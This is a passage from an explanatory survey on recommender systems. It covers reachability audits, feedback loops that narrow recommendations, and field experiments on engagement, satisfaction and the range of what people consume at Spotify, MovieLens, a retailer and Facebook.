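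Users also had slightly more recourse after rating five random films than after rating the five with the highest predicted scores. In a separate test with 20 new films, users had to distort their ratings less to reach a given film when the 20 were random. Films with high predicted scores give users little opportunity to tell the system anything new. Dean and colleagues suggest that services could consider recourse when choosing which films to ask new users to rate.

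### The same predictions with nothing out of reach

Many recommenders include some randomness, so an item may have a small chance of appearing instead of no chance. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, adapt the definition to such systems. They assume that the system picks an item at random with these probabilities:

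P(item *i*) = exp(β × score of *i*) ÷ (sum of exp(β × score) over all candidate items)

As β grows, the choice becomes less random, until the system picks the top-scoring item almost every time. An item's maximum reachability for a user is the highest probability of being picked that she can give it through any permitted action. For the models in question, a computer can find this maximum efficiently.

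The user at (1, 1) has a 29% chance of getting the crime comedy when β is 1 and a 6% chance when β is 10. If she could move her vector anywhere, she could bring that chance to about 29% at any value of β, but no higher. She could bring the probability of any of the other three films as close to 100% as she liked. Randomness therefore gives the crime comedy some exposure, but a user who wants it has no way to get it reliably.

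Curmei and colleagues then show how to make every item reachable without changing any current prediction. They add one number to each item's vector, √(*C*² − *L*²), where *L* is the vector's original length and *C* is the length of the longest item vector. They also add a zero to every user's vector, so the new number is always multiplied by zero and the scores stay the same. All the item vectors now have length *C*, so they lie on a sphere, and each one is a corner of their convex hull.

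The longest of the four film vectors is the documentary's, with a squared length of 2. The new vectors are:

- thriller: (1, 0, 1)
- comedy: (0, 1, 1)
- documentary: (−1, −1, 0)
- crime comedy: (0.4, 0.4, 1.30)

The user who was at (1, 1) is now at (1, 1, 0), and her scores are still 1, 1, −2 and 0.8. If she changes her ratings so that her vector becomes (0, 0, 1), the thriller and the comedy each score 1, the documentary scores 0, and the crime comedy ranks first with 1.30. Leaving ties aside, all 24 orderings of the four films are now possible, compared with 12 in two dimensions.

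The construction requires that a user can adjust at least one more rating than the original model had dimensions, three in this case, and that the rated films are sufficiently varied. It also assumes that ratings can take any value, which a five-star scale does not allow.

The example shows that a system can keep items within reach without giving up accuracy, and that one cannot tell from an accuracy score whether items are out of reach. The two models make identical predictions, so they would get the same result in any test on stored ratings. Yet availability with one place on the page is 75% in the first model and 100% in the second.

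The construction is more useful as a proof than as a design. The new number depends only on how short a film's original vector was, so it doesn't represent any kind of taste. The guarantee also covers only current predictions, because after the next rating the two models may update a user's vector differently, and one may become more accurate than the other.

Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, compared many versions of a matrix factorisation model on film ratings and product reviews. Some pairs were almost equally good at ranking but had very different catalogue coverage. Models with more dimensions could achieve higher coverage, but a developer who looked only at ranking quality might reasonably choose one with fewer dimensions to save memory.

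Ohsaka and Togashi trace this to the number of rankings a model can produce. A model with one dimension can produce only two rankings, an order and its reverse. With *d* dimensions and *n* items, it can produce at most *n*^(2*d*). For 10,000 films and 16 dimensions, this limit is 10^128, but the films can be ordered in more than 10^35,000 ways. The limit also applies to many neural networks, because large services often use one network to produce a user vector and another to produce an item vector, then multiply the two as matrix factorisation does.

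### Popular items and neighbouring items

Curmei and colleagues audited models that recommend films, music and news. They compared each item's default chance of being recommended with the highest chance users could give it through their own actions.

On a dataset of about a million film ratings, matrix factorisation strongly favoured films with high average ratings by default, with a rank correlation of 0.87. In the best case for users, the correlation fell to 0.57. For a neighbourhood model, which predicts a rating from the user's ratings of similar films, the correlation was 0.95 by default and 0.94 in the best case, so users could do almost nothing about the bias. There was no clear pattern when popularity was measured by the number of ratings, whereas Dean and colleagues had found one.

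Users of the neighbourhood model also had little control over their recommendations when they could rate only the films it was about to recommend. Those films tend to be similar to one another, so rating them has no effect on whether the model recommends very different films. Users had much more control when they could change their ratings of randomly chosen films from their history.

### Reaching a whole page

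Reachability concerns one item at a time, but people usually choose from a page of several. A user may be able to reach each of two films separately but not get both on the same page.

Suppose four films have vectors of equal length that point north, east, south and west. Each vector is a corner of the square they form, so each film can rank first for some user. If the page shows two films, a user whose vector points north-east gets the northern and eastern ones. But no user can get both the northern and southern films, because any change to the user's vector that raises one film's score lowers the other's by the same amount.

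Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that when a search engine represents queries and documents as vectors of a given dimension, a large enough collection contains sets of documents that no query can return together as its top results. This limit applies even to vectors of equal length, which nearly all the leading models use and which allow each document to rank first for some query.

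To estimate how the number of dimensions limits the number of documents, researchers ignored language and let a computer place the vectors wherever they worked best to make every possible pair of documents the top two results for some query. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated that 512 dimensions would be enough for about 500,000 documents and 4,096 for about 250 million. Real models would do worse, because their vectors also have to reflect what the documents say.

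This matters for the two lists of five compared earlier, because a recommender of this type might let a user reach a thriller, a comedy, a documentary, a drama and a concert individually without ever showing all five on one page.

### Several rounds and other people

Some users see a narrow range of recommendations because they want to, such as a subscriber who loves westerns and watches nothing else. In *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022) contrast such users with a job seeker who wants to change industry. She edits her profile and search history several times but still doesn't see suitable jobs that are on the site. If she has the qualifications, this suggests that the system gives her too little control. The paper's version of reachability limits how many pieces of information a user may change, since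 someone who must change hundreds of ratings to see one job has little control in practice.

They also propose measuring stability, or how little a user's recommendations change when other people's data change. If a few strangers can alter a user's recommendations by rating items strategically, she has less control over them, even if she can change them a lot herself.

*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends both measures over several rounds, in which each recommendation depends on the user's response to the one before. It also distinguishes between past and future control. A person who sees only cat videos had past control if rating them badly would have brought her other things, so her own choices explain the narrow recommendations. If she starts watching dog videos now and still gets only cats, she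 lacks future control, and the system is at fault.

They compared matrix factorisation with a recurrent neural network, which uses the order of a user's ratings, on the same million film ratings. Users could reach items more easily with matrix factorisation than with the network, and more easily in five rounds than in one. But matrix factorisation also let other people affect a user's recommendations more. For most pairs of users, one person's ratings changed the other's recommendations either almost completely or hardly at all. Making a system more responsive to a user's own ratings may therefore also make it easier to manipulate.

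The paper contradicts itself on randomness. Its conclusion says that more randomness increases reachability, but in its experiments, users could increase an item's probability by a much larger factor when there was less randomness, sometimes about 1,000. Such figures can mislead, because a 1,000-fold increase only raises a one-in-a-million chance to one in a thousand. Curmei and colleagues had found that more randomness raises the average maximum probability, while less randomness increases the effect of the user's actions relative to doing nothing. Both findings can be true because randomness gives more items some exposure but gives users less control over the outcome.

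### Audits of newer systems

The convex-hull result applies to systems that score items by multiplying vectors. Many newer systems are more complicated, but an auditor can still test them from outside by simulating users and recording which items they find.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Steer the Black-Box?*, tested five recommenders, including neural networks that read a sequence of clicks and one based on a language model. Simulated users, controlled by a language model, clicked on items to try to get the recommender to show as many items as possible from a target group, such as a film genre. After 20 rounds, 26 of these users together had found between 4% and 27% of the target films, depending on the recommender. In a longer test of 200 rounds, the best group levelled off at about 55%.

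Rare genres were hard to reach, and so was romance. The simulated users found only 6.8% of the 44 film noirs in the catalogue and 6.4% of the 471 romance films, compared with 19.6% of the war films. Zhou and colleagues think romance films were hard to reach because they are too varied to form a clear cluster, so clicking on one does little to bring up the others.

They take the 55% ceiling as a sign that the system cannot reliably retrieve nearly half of the target items, which may be too strong a conclusion. In the 20-round test, 100 simulated users who clicked at random found more items than the 26 skilled ones with all five recommenders, so the skilled users had missed items that were reachable. An outside test can prove that an item is reachable, but it cannot distinguish items that are hard to reach from those that are impossible to reach. The totals also combine what many users found,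 so a single user could reach fewer items.

A service can also let users reach more by giving them new kinds of action. In *CTRL-Rec*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) let users describe what they want in ordinary language, such as films with bad weather, and add a score for how well each item fits the request. They picked pairs of people from a dataset of 32 million film ratings and tested how closely one person's recommendations could be made to resemble the other's. Filters for genre and decade closed most of the gap between people with very different tastes. Written requests then closed up to about 45% of what remained.

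A user's request can bring up a film that the recommender left out only if it affects the stage that selects candidate films, since later stages only reorder that selection. In a small study, 19 users of the film site Letterboxd rated their control at 5.4 out of 7 when they had both written requests and filters, and at 4.4 when they had filters alone. They marked about the same share of films as interesting in both cases.

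When a recommender has several stages, it can be hard to tell why an item is missing. *FunnelAudit* (2026) examines why *Mary Poppins* did not make one user's top ten in a system that collects candidates by several routes. The film appeared only when one route was switched off and another part of the system was also changed. An auditor who tested one component at a time would have wrongly concluded that the route played no part.

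### Actions few users would take

Reachability describes the best case for a user. To achieve it, she would need to know how the model works and choose her ratings strategically, and she might have to give bad ratings to films she loves. Curmei and colleagues therefore treat good reachability as necessary but not sufficient. Users can do nothing to make an unreachable item appear, and even a reachable one may never appear for anyone who uses the service normally. Dean and colleagues warn that an audit with an unrealistic measure of how hard it is for users to reach items could "lend an appearance of fairness without substance".

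Recourse also counts every item equally, as the simplest freedom ranking does, so a user who can reach 5,000 films she would hate has more recourse than one who can reach 500 she would enjoy.

*AgentRecommender* (2026) describes AI agents that explore a service's recommender on a user's behalf and collect items that meet the user's requirements. The agents can do only what an ordinary user could do, and they have no access to the service's database or other people's records. In tests with films, music and shopping, they produced recommendations that met the requirements when the services' own recommenders did not. Such agents make distant items easier to reach, but they still cannot bring up an item that no action available to the user would reach.

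## How feedback loops narrow recommendations

A reachability audit examines a recommender at one point in time. But services keep retraining their recommenders on what users do, which depends on what the recommender showed them. This feedback loop can narrow recommendations even if nobody's tastes change.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a video site is trying to learn how often a new user clicks on thrillers and documentaries. If it showed her plenty of both, she would click on 10% of the thrillers and 12% of the documentaries. But it has shown her only a few of each, and by chance its estimates are 11% for thrillers and 8% for documentaries. The loop then runs as follows:

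1. The site fills her page with thrillers, because they have the higher estimate.
2. She clicks on about one in ten. She can't click on a documentary, because the page doesn't contain any.
3. The site adds her clicks to the log and retrains. Its estimate for thrillers moves from 11% to the correct 10%. Its estimate for documentaries stays at 8%, because the log has no new evidence about them.
4. Thrillers still have the higher estimate, so the site fills the next page with them too.

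The site never records her preference for documentaries. If it had overestimated her interest in them instead, it would have shown them to her, and her clicks would have corrected the estimate. The loop therefore tends to correct overestimates but not underestimates. Many systems also favour items with many clicks. In those systems, documentaries fall further behind every round, because only items on the page can gain clicks.

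Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) call this kind of feedback "self-censoring" in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. They found that after a temporary boost for one rarely shown kind of video ended, a short-video platform recommended more related videos.

### Why measured accuracy can rise

When the site showed thrillers and documentaries equally often, its estimates were off by 1 percentage point for thrillers and 4 for documentaries, an average error of 2.5. Once its recent log contains only thrillers, the measured error falls to zero. An engineer who checks predictions against the log will see only an improvement, even though the estimate for documentaries is as wrong as before and the user clicks less often than she would on a page of documentaries.

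Comparisons between recommenders have a related bias. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, point out that stored data favour methods similar to the one running when people made their choices. The MovieLens ratings that Dean and colleagues used in their audit come from a website that recommends films by collaborative filtering, a family of methods that predict what a person will like from the behaviour of other users. These methods, which include matrix factorisation, will probably score better on MovieLens data than they deserve.

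### Do users become more alike?

Chaney and colleagues simulated communities of 100 users to see what repeated retraining does. Each user has fixed tastes and can predict fairly well how much they will value an item. In every round, ten new items arrive and each user picks one item they have not had before. Users multiply the value they expect from an item by its rank on the page raised to the power of −0.8, so they choose the item in tenth place over the one in first only if it looks more than six times as valuable.

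The simulation runs for ten rounds without a recommender, then for 90 rounds in which the system makes recommendations and retrains every round. It tests four common methods, which rank items by popularity, by their attributes, by what a user's friends chose, or by matrix factorisation. It compares them with a random ranking and with an ideal ranking that uses each user's true preferences.

The researchers used the Jaccard index to measure how similar two users were. The index is the number of items both users have consumed divided by the number that at least one has consumed. Two people who have each watched 20 films, ten of them the same, score 10 ÷ 30, or 0.33. The researchers compared each user with the other user the system identified as most similar.

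When the system trained only once, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the level under the ideal ranking. With repeated training, all four methods pushed it above that level. The overlap kept growing without a matching gain in the items' value to users, and the users who got the least value generally had the most excess overlap. In a preliminary test, reweighting the training data to account for the influence of past recommendations raised utility and reduced the overlap, which suggests that the logged data caused at least part of the problem.

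The result depends heavily on how the researchers paired users. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation and at first paired users by their true tastes instead of by the system's model of them. This changed one line of code among hundreds. Matrix factorisation and attribute matching now made users less alike than the ideal ranking did. Both ways of pairing users are reasonable, but they measure different things. A system gives similar recommendations to people it models as similar, so their histories are likely to overlap whether or not they have the same tastes.

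Chaney and colleagues also compared randomly chosen pairs of users, which avoids this problem, and again found more overlap than under the ideal ranking. Popularity ranking increased overlap the most and attribute matching the least. But users can overlap heavily even when each of them watches a varied selection. For example, two people who watch the same thriller, documentary and concert have an overlap of 1.

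### Users who accept every recommendation

In *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020) measured each user's range directly. They trained a matrix factorisation model on 94,157 film ratings by 1,000 MovieLens users. In each round, the system recommended 100 new films to every simulated user, added the users' ratings to its data and retrained.

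The study described each film by how relevant 1,128 tags, such as "futuristic" and "humorous", were to it. The range of films within a recommendation list, measured by how dissimilar they were, fell by about 7%, from 6.75 before the simulation to 6.30 by the tenth round. One randomly chosen user's recommendations were varied at first, but by the fortieth round they were concentrated on films with tags such as "sci-fi" and "war".

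Noordeh and colleagues call the effect profound and stress that the drop was seven times the statistical uncertainty. That makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that a 7% drop is large. The simulated users also behave very differently from real ones. They watch everything the system recommends, 4,000 films each over 40 rounds, and give every film exactly the rating the system predicted. Even a wrong prediction is therefore recorded as a rating that confirms it. The system's accuracy on the new ratings is perfect by construction, whatever the users would really have thought of the films.

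The researchers then tried to free one user from the narrow range by changing only that user's ratings. They used several optimisation methods and simpler tactics, such as giving high ratings to the films furthest from the user's history. None of these significantly increased the variety of the recommendations. The researchers conclude that a single user cannot feasibly escape, but their failure to find a way does not prove that none exists. A reachability calculation could test this more directly.

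### A majority with popular tastes and a minority with niche ones

A service can neglect some users even when its estimates are right on average. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar model a service that shows two items in each round, and the user picks the better one or neither. In their main example, a popular item has a base value of 1 for everyone, and picking nothing has a base value of 0. A niche item has fans, who make up a fraction *p* of users. It is worth (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* to each fan and −1 to everyone else, so its average value is 0. If 5% of users are fans, each values it at 19.

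The values also vary randomly from one round to the next, so users sometimes pick an item with a lower base value. If the two items on the page have base values *a* and *b*, then:

P(user picks something) = (e^*a* + e^*b*) ÷ (1 + e^*a* + e^*b*)

expected utility = ln(1 + e^*a* + e^*b*)

With two popular items, users pick something 84% of the time and have an expected utility of 1.86. Suppose the service replaces one of them with a niche item. Users who aren't fans now pick something 76% of the time, and their utility falls to 1.41. Fans almost always pick something, and their utility rises to 19. Across all users, engagement falls from 84% to 77%, while utility rises from 1.86 to 2.29.

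Engagement misses most of this benefit because a click counts the same however much the user enjoys the item. Fans already picked something 84% of the time, so the niche item can raise their engagement by at most 16 percentage points, even though their utility is ten times higher. Besbes and his co-authors prove that if fans are rare enough, the policy that maximises engagement never shows a niche item to anyone. The log then contains no choices of niche items, so the service cannot find out who the fans are.

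Their alternative is to show every new user one popular and one niche item, then update the probability that the user is a fan. If that probability falls below *p*, the service switches to popular items only. A user who isn't a fan picks the niche item 9% of the time, so one round is usually enough to trigger the switch. The table compares this policy with showing only popular items when fans are extremely rare. The discount factor is the weight the service gives each round relative to the one before. At 0, only the current round counts.

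| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |

A patient service loses almost no engagement from the mixed start, because the trial is short and fans benefit in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.99, the model's formulas show that the mixed start increases engagement once more than about 0.6% of users are fans. In that case the service's mistake is impatience, and measuring clicks better over the long term would be enough to correct it.

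The large gains in utility come mostly from the assumption that the rarer fans are, the more they love the niche item. If 5% of users were fans but valued it at 3 instead of 19, average utility would rise by only about 3.5%, even if the service already knew who every fan was. The model also has only one kind of niche item, while a real catalogue has thousands, and a service that tried each of them on every user would lose much more engagement.

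The policy in the table requires the service to know how much users value each kind of item. A simpler policy shows mixed pages for a fixed number of rounds, then shows only the type the user picked more often. In numerical tests with a wider spread of tastes, this simpler policy also produced large gains in utility with little loss of engagement when few users liked the niche items.

### Users can narrow their own choices

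Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, offer a rival explanation in which users narrow their own range of choices and recommendations widen it. They wanted to explain an earlier study's finding that film viewers' choices narrowed over time even when they did not follow recommendations.

In their model, people don't know how much they will like an item until they try it, and trying it also teaches them something about similar items. Suppose four films are arranged in a circle, each with two neighbours and one film opposite. A user expects a value of 0 from each film, and each step around the circle halves how much she learns about one film by watching another. She watches the first film and finds it worth 0.5. She now expects 0.25 from each neighbour and 0.125 from the film opposite, so she watches a neighbour next.

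If the first film is worth −0.5 instead, she expects −0.25 from its neighbours and −0.125 from the film opposite. If she cares only about expected value, she will choose the film opposite. But she is less uncertain about the neighbours, with a variance of 0.75 compared with 0.94 for the film opposite, so if she dislikes risk enough, she will choose another film similar to the one she disliked.

Aridor and colleagues simulated users who each choose 20 items out of 200. Without recommendations, each user's successive choices became more and more similar. A recommender that showed users how much people in general value each item led them to more distant parts of the catalogue, which widened each user's range. An ideal recommender with exact data on everyone's tastes widened it further. But recommendations also made users more alike, because the same information led them all to the same parts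 of the catalogue.

A wider range did not always leave users better off. Among users who were indifferent to risk and had no recommendations, those with the most varied histories tended to be the least satisfied. They kept trying different items because earlier ones had disappointed them, while the others had found something they liked and chose similar items.

In this model, accuracy can also mislead by rewarding recommendations the user didn't need. Someone who loved the film *John Wick* will probably enjoy its sequel, so a system that recommends it will score well for accuracy. But she could have worked that out herself and might have watched it anyway. Aridor and colleagues argue that a recommendation should get credit only for improving on what the user would have chosen without it.

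The disagreement with Chaney and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Aridor's model leaves out the feedback loop, because its recommender is told from the start exactly how much people in general value each item and never has to learn from a log that its own recommendations have distorted. The simulation by Chaney and colleagues includes no users who change their minds about one item after trying another, which is the other mechanism. As Winecoff and colleagues note, the two studies agree where they measure the same thing, since both find that recommendations make users more alike.

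### Recent simulations

Researchers can partly separate these explanations by changing how often simulated users follow recommendations. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, tested eight recommenders this way with data on 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 listeners on the music site Last.fm. The simulations covered two years, with monthly retraining. In each simulation, users picked from the system's top 20 items with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, which the study varied from 0 to 1. Otherwise they chose for themselves, mostly from items that were popular overall or that they had often chosen before.

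After the two years, users with higher adoption rates generally spread their consumption more evenly over the items they had tried, especially on Last.fm. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), an earlier paper by the group, concluded from the Amazon data that the loop increases individual diversity. The 2026 paper calls such gains illusory because each user's consumption became less even over time at every adoption rate.

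But the adoption rates included zero, where nobody follows the recommender, so recommendations alone can't explain the decline over time. Some of it probably comes from the simulated users' habit of returning to old favourites, which is closer to Aridor's explanation. The measure also ignores how many items a person has tried. Someone who plays two artists equally often counts as more diverse than someone who plays 50 but has a few favourites.

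The evidence that recommenders concentrate demand across the whole community is stronger, though the effect varies by system and market. The study measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every item sells equally and approaches 1 if a few items take nearly all sales. With one recommender on the Amazon data, the coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everyone always did. Three of the eight recommenders more than doubled the overlap between customers. On Last.fm, where the catalogue is larger and listeners have less in common, overlap never rose by more than about 15%.

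Newer, generative recommenders may narrow recommendations less than conventional ones. They represent each product as a short sequence of codes and recommend a product by generating its sequence. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared two recommenders of each kind over 15 rounds of retraining, using language models to simulate 5,000 shoppers for office products and 20,000 for toys and games. The generative systems generally kept each shopper's recommendations more varied and were slower to make shoppers resemble one another.

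They still narrowed in another way, by using fewer of the available codes as the rounds went on. When a code falls out of use, a whole group of products with similar codes can disappear from the recommendations. Narrowing was worse when the codes reflected which products the same people bought than when they reflected what the products were. Larger models kept recommending more of the niche products. Unlike real shoppers, the simulated shoppers had to choose one item from every list, however poor, and could not search elsewhere or leave.

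### Creators adapt to the ranking

All these simulations assume that the ranking doesn't affect which items get made. In the one by Chaney and colleagues, for example, ten new items arrive each round with the same mix of attributes, whatever users have chosen. On a real video site, a creator whose documentaries get 2,000 views and whose thriller reviews get 10,000 has good reason to make more reviews. Chaney and colleagues mention this possibility, noting that Amazon and Netflix already use data on their customers' behaviour to decide what to produce.

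*Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026), a commentary in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, applies the idea to social media. Ranking by engagement rewards some messages, posters learn which ones spread, and the supply of messages gradually changes for everyone. Clementson argues that this could do serious harm even if experiments find little effect on individual users' beliefs.

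An ordinary A/B test is poorly suited to detecting how creators adapt to a new ranking. If a site tests the ranking on 10% of its users, creators still earn most of their views under the old one and have little reason to adapt. Any who do adapt change the supply for both groups of users, so comparing the groups misses that effect too.

When creators adapt to recommendations, they also affect people who avoid them. Those people can find documentaries that the ranking hides by searching or switching to a chronological feed, but they can't watch documentaries that creators never made.

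## What field experiments show about engagement, satisfaction and range

Simulations of feedback loops depend on assumptions about how people behave, so researchers have also studied real listeners, shoppers and readers. Recommendations can affect how satisfied people are, the range of items they see (exposure), the range they play, read or buy (consumption), and the items they can reach. Any of these can change without the others. For example, a listener may be delighted with a feed full of true-crime podcasts, even though its range is narrow.

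### Personalised podcasts narrowed listening

The clearest evidence that higher engagement can come with narrower consumption is from Spotify. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) analyse an experiment on 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries, which ran for two weeks from 18 April 2019. None of them had ever played or followed a podcast on Spotify, and all visited the app's Home page during the experiment.

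Spotify randomly divided them into two groups and gave everyone a shelf of ten podcasts, labelled "Podcasts to Try", in second place on the Home page. Each person in the control group saw the ten podcasts most popular among people of their gender, age group and country. In the treatment group, a neural network picked ten podcasts for each person based on their music listening and demographic details. The selection did not change, and the shelf disappeared once the person played or followed any podcast, so any difference between the groups arose without a feedback loop.

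Personalisation raised the average number of podcasts played per person by 28.9%, from 0.077 in the control group to about 0.099 in the treatment group. Averages this low mean that at least nine in ten people in each group played none. The increase came from people who would otherwise not have listened at all. Holtz and colleagues estimate that those who would have played something with either shelf played slightly fewer podcasts with the personalised one.

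Holtz and colleagues measured each listener's range as the Shannon entropy of that person's plays across Spotify's 13 podcast categories, such as comedy, true crime and sport. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower in the personalised group. But the personalised shelf also changed who became a listener, so this comparison is between different sets of people. The researchers therefore used a statistical model to estimate the effect on people who would have listened either way, and found an average drop of 0.07. On this scale, an even split between two categories scores 0.69 and a single category scores 0, so the estimated drop is about the same as if one listener in ten had gone from an even split to a single category.

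Listeners also became less alike. A measure of how much each listener's mix of categories differed from the group average rose 6%, from 0.710 to 0.753.

The experiment changed only the Home page, but listening also changed in the rest of the app, which includes search and each user's saved library. The table shows how the personalised group differed from the control group.

| | Home page | Rest of the app |
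|---|---|---|
| Podcasts played per person | +55.8% | +10.5% |
| Entropy of each listener's plays | −17.7% | −3.3% |
| Differences between listeners | +14.0% | No clear change |

Holtz and colleagues suggest that personalised recommendations may have influenced what people looked for on their own. A simpler explanation is that the shelf vanished after the first play, so people who discovered a podcast there may have used search or the library to hear more of it.

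Entropy across categories is a rough measure when people play so little. The calculation divides each play equally among the podcast's category labels, so someone who plays one podcast scores 0 if it is labelled only "comedy" but 0.69 if it is labelled both "comedy" and "music". Holtz and colleagues could not tell how much of the drop occurred because the personalised podcasts had fewer labels.

The direction of the result also depends on who is included. Entropy was higher in the personalised group when the calculation included everyone and counted people who played nothing as having zero entropy, because more people in that group started listening.

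Both shelves were designed only to get people to play podcasts, so the experiment compares personalisation with popularity, not engagement with some other goal. A system that personalised its choices to maximise satisfaction might have narrowed people's listening just as much.

With these qualifications, the Spotify result is evidence of narrower consumption. The experiment did not measure satisfaction, and it is not evidence that users had fewer options, since both groups kept access to search and the catalogue. Holtz and colleagues also cite a field experiment on a news site in which personalisation narrowed what individuals read, even in sections without personalised content.

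Narrower listening could eventually cost Spotify money. In an earlier study of its users, those with more varied listening were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. That study was observational, so varied listening may be a sign of enthusiasm for music. But if variety does help keep users, a two-week test that counts plays will overstate the value of personalisation.

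### Film viewers who followed recommendations

Research on the film site MovieLens suggests the opposite. In Nguyen (2014), a team used the site's records to follow individual users over time. MovieLens recommends films but doesn't show them, so the team treated the films people rated as the films they had watched.

The researchers discarded each user's first 15 ratings, because MovieLens suggests films to new users to learn their tastes. They also discarded the next three months of ratings, when people might still be entering films they had seen before joining. They divided the rest into blocks of ten consecutive ratings and used descriptive tags to measure how similar the films in each block were.

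The team then compared two groups. "Followers" had taken recommendations from MovieLens in at least half of their blocks, and "ignorers" had never taken any. The films that the site recommended became more alike over time, and so did the films that people rated. But the range of films narrowed less among followers than among ignorers. In the full paper, *Exploring the filter bubble*, Nguyen, Hui and their co-authors describe the narrowing of recommendations as slight, and report that people who took recommendations also rated films more positively.

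The team concluded that people's choices narrow naturally as their preferences develop, and that recommendations can slow this narrowing. To explain this finding, Aridor and colleagues later built their model of users who narrow their own choices. But users in the MovieLens study decided for themselves whether to follow recommendations, so it was not an experiment. Someone who joins the site to explore unfamiliar films might follow more recommendations and also keep a wider range, even if the recommendations have no effect on range.

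The study found that exposure narrowed over time and that consumption narrowed in both groups. The higher ratings suggest that followers were more satisfied with what they watched. The study does not show whether any films were inaccessible.

### A shop with and without recommendations

Lee and Hosanagar (2019), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, report a randomized experiment that compared showing recommendations with showing none. It ran for two weeks in August 2013 on the Canadian website of one of North America's largest retailers, and covered 1,138,238 visitors and 82,290 products, from groceries to video games.

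Visitors in the control group saw no recommendations when they opened a product's page. About 10% of visitors saw a panel of items that people who viewed the product had also viewed. About another 10% saw items that the product's buyers had also bought. Both panels used collaborative filtering, and the retailer recalculated product similarity every three days.

The paper's 2017 manuscript reports that both panels concentrated sales on fewer kinds of product, and the panel based on purchases had the larger effect. With that panel, the five most popular of the shop's several hundred subcategories took 14.5% of purchases, compared with 10.0% in the control group. The share of the most popular subcategory rose from 2.2% to 5.6%.

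Individual shoppers did not clearly narrow their range. Lee and Hosanagar measured how unevenly each person's purchases were spread over the subcategories and found no consistent difference between the groups. They had little data for this measure, because only about 1.5% of visitors bought anything and most buyers bought a single item. A person with one purchase has the same score whatever the item is, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

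Among people who bought films, recommendations widened the range of genres each person bought but made sales as a whole more concentrated. Action was the leading genre in the control group, while comedy led with the purchase-based panel, with a market share 11 percentage points higher than action's share in the control group. More people bought across genres, but they moved into the same few. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* had already used a mathematical model to show that this was possible, because a recommender can lead each person to new products while leading everyone to the same ones.

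In this shop, less popular products sold more with recommendations than without them. They lost market share only because popular products gained more. A falling share can therefore look as though recommendations are reducing choice by pushing niche products out of the market, even when those products are selling more.

The experiment therefore shows that consumption became more concentrated across the community, with no clear narrowing for individuals. It did not measure satisfaction. The panel gave shoppers another way to reach products, and the experiment did not remove any.

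### Why the results differ

Holtz and colleagues give an example of how each person's range can grow while a community's range shrinks. Four people each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. A recommender then leads all of them to consume A and B. Each person now consumes two items instead of one, but the community consumes two instead of four. This is close to what happened among the retailer's film buyers.

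The same example in reverse resembles the Spotify result. Suppose everyone starts with the same popular list and consumes A and B. A personalised system then replaces the list, giving one person only A, another only B, another only C and another only D. Each person's range shrinks from two items to one, and people differ more from one another in what they consume.

Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the baseline, which differed in all three studies.

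| Study | Baseline | Unit of range | Each person's range | Across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz and colleagues | A list of popular podcasts | 13 podcast categories | Narrower | Larger differences between listeners |
| Nguyen | Users who ignored recommendations | Tags of films, ten at a time | Narrowed less over time | — |
| Lee and Hosanagar | No recommendations | Product subcategories | No clear change | Sales more concentrated |

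Measured range also depends on whether one counts titles or categories. Someone who plays ten different true-crime podcasts has a range of ten by title but one by category. A personalised system that introduces a true-crime fan to nine more such podcasts would therefore increase their measured range by title but not by category.

The two measures of the whole community also differ from each other. Suppose four people each listen equally to all four categories. If each instead listens only to a category of their own, total listening is still spread evenly across the categories, but the people no longer have anything in common. The Gini coefficient, which Lee and Hosanagar used, is the same in both cases, while the Spotify measure of differences between listeners is higher in the second.

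The results are compatible, because replacing a shared list of popular items with a personalised one can narrow each person's consumption, while adding recommendations to a shop that had none may not. A claim that "recommenders narrow choice" needs to include what the recommender is compared with, whose range changed and how the researchers measured it.

### Points for comments

None of these studies shows how well engagement tracks what users want. That depends partly on which behaviour a service counts as engagement. Facebook changed which behaviour it favoured in January 2018, when it announced that its News Feed would prioritise "meaningful social interactions", especially among friends and family. The company wanted people to talk to one another more and watch fewer videos passively. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

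*The Wall Street Journal* described the metric in September 2021, using leaked internal documents. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth 5, and a substantial comment or message was worth 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to the relationship between the people involved. Before this adjustment, ten substantial comments counted as much as 300 likes, whether the commenters were having a conversation or a fight.

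Facebook's own researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that the change had led them to post more attacks on their opponents. One Polish party's social media team estimated that 80% of its posts were now negative, up from half.

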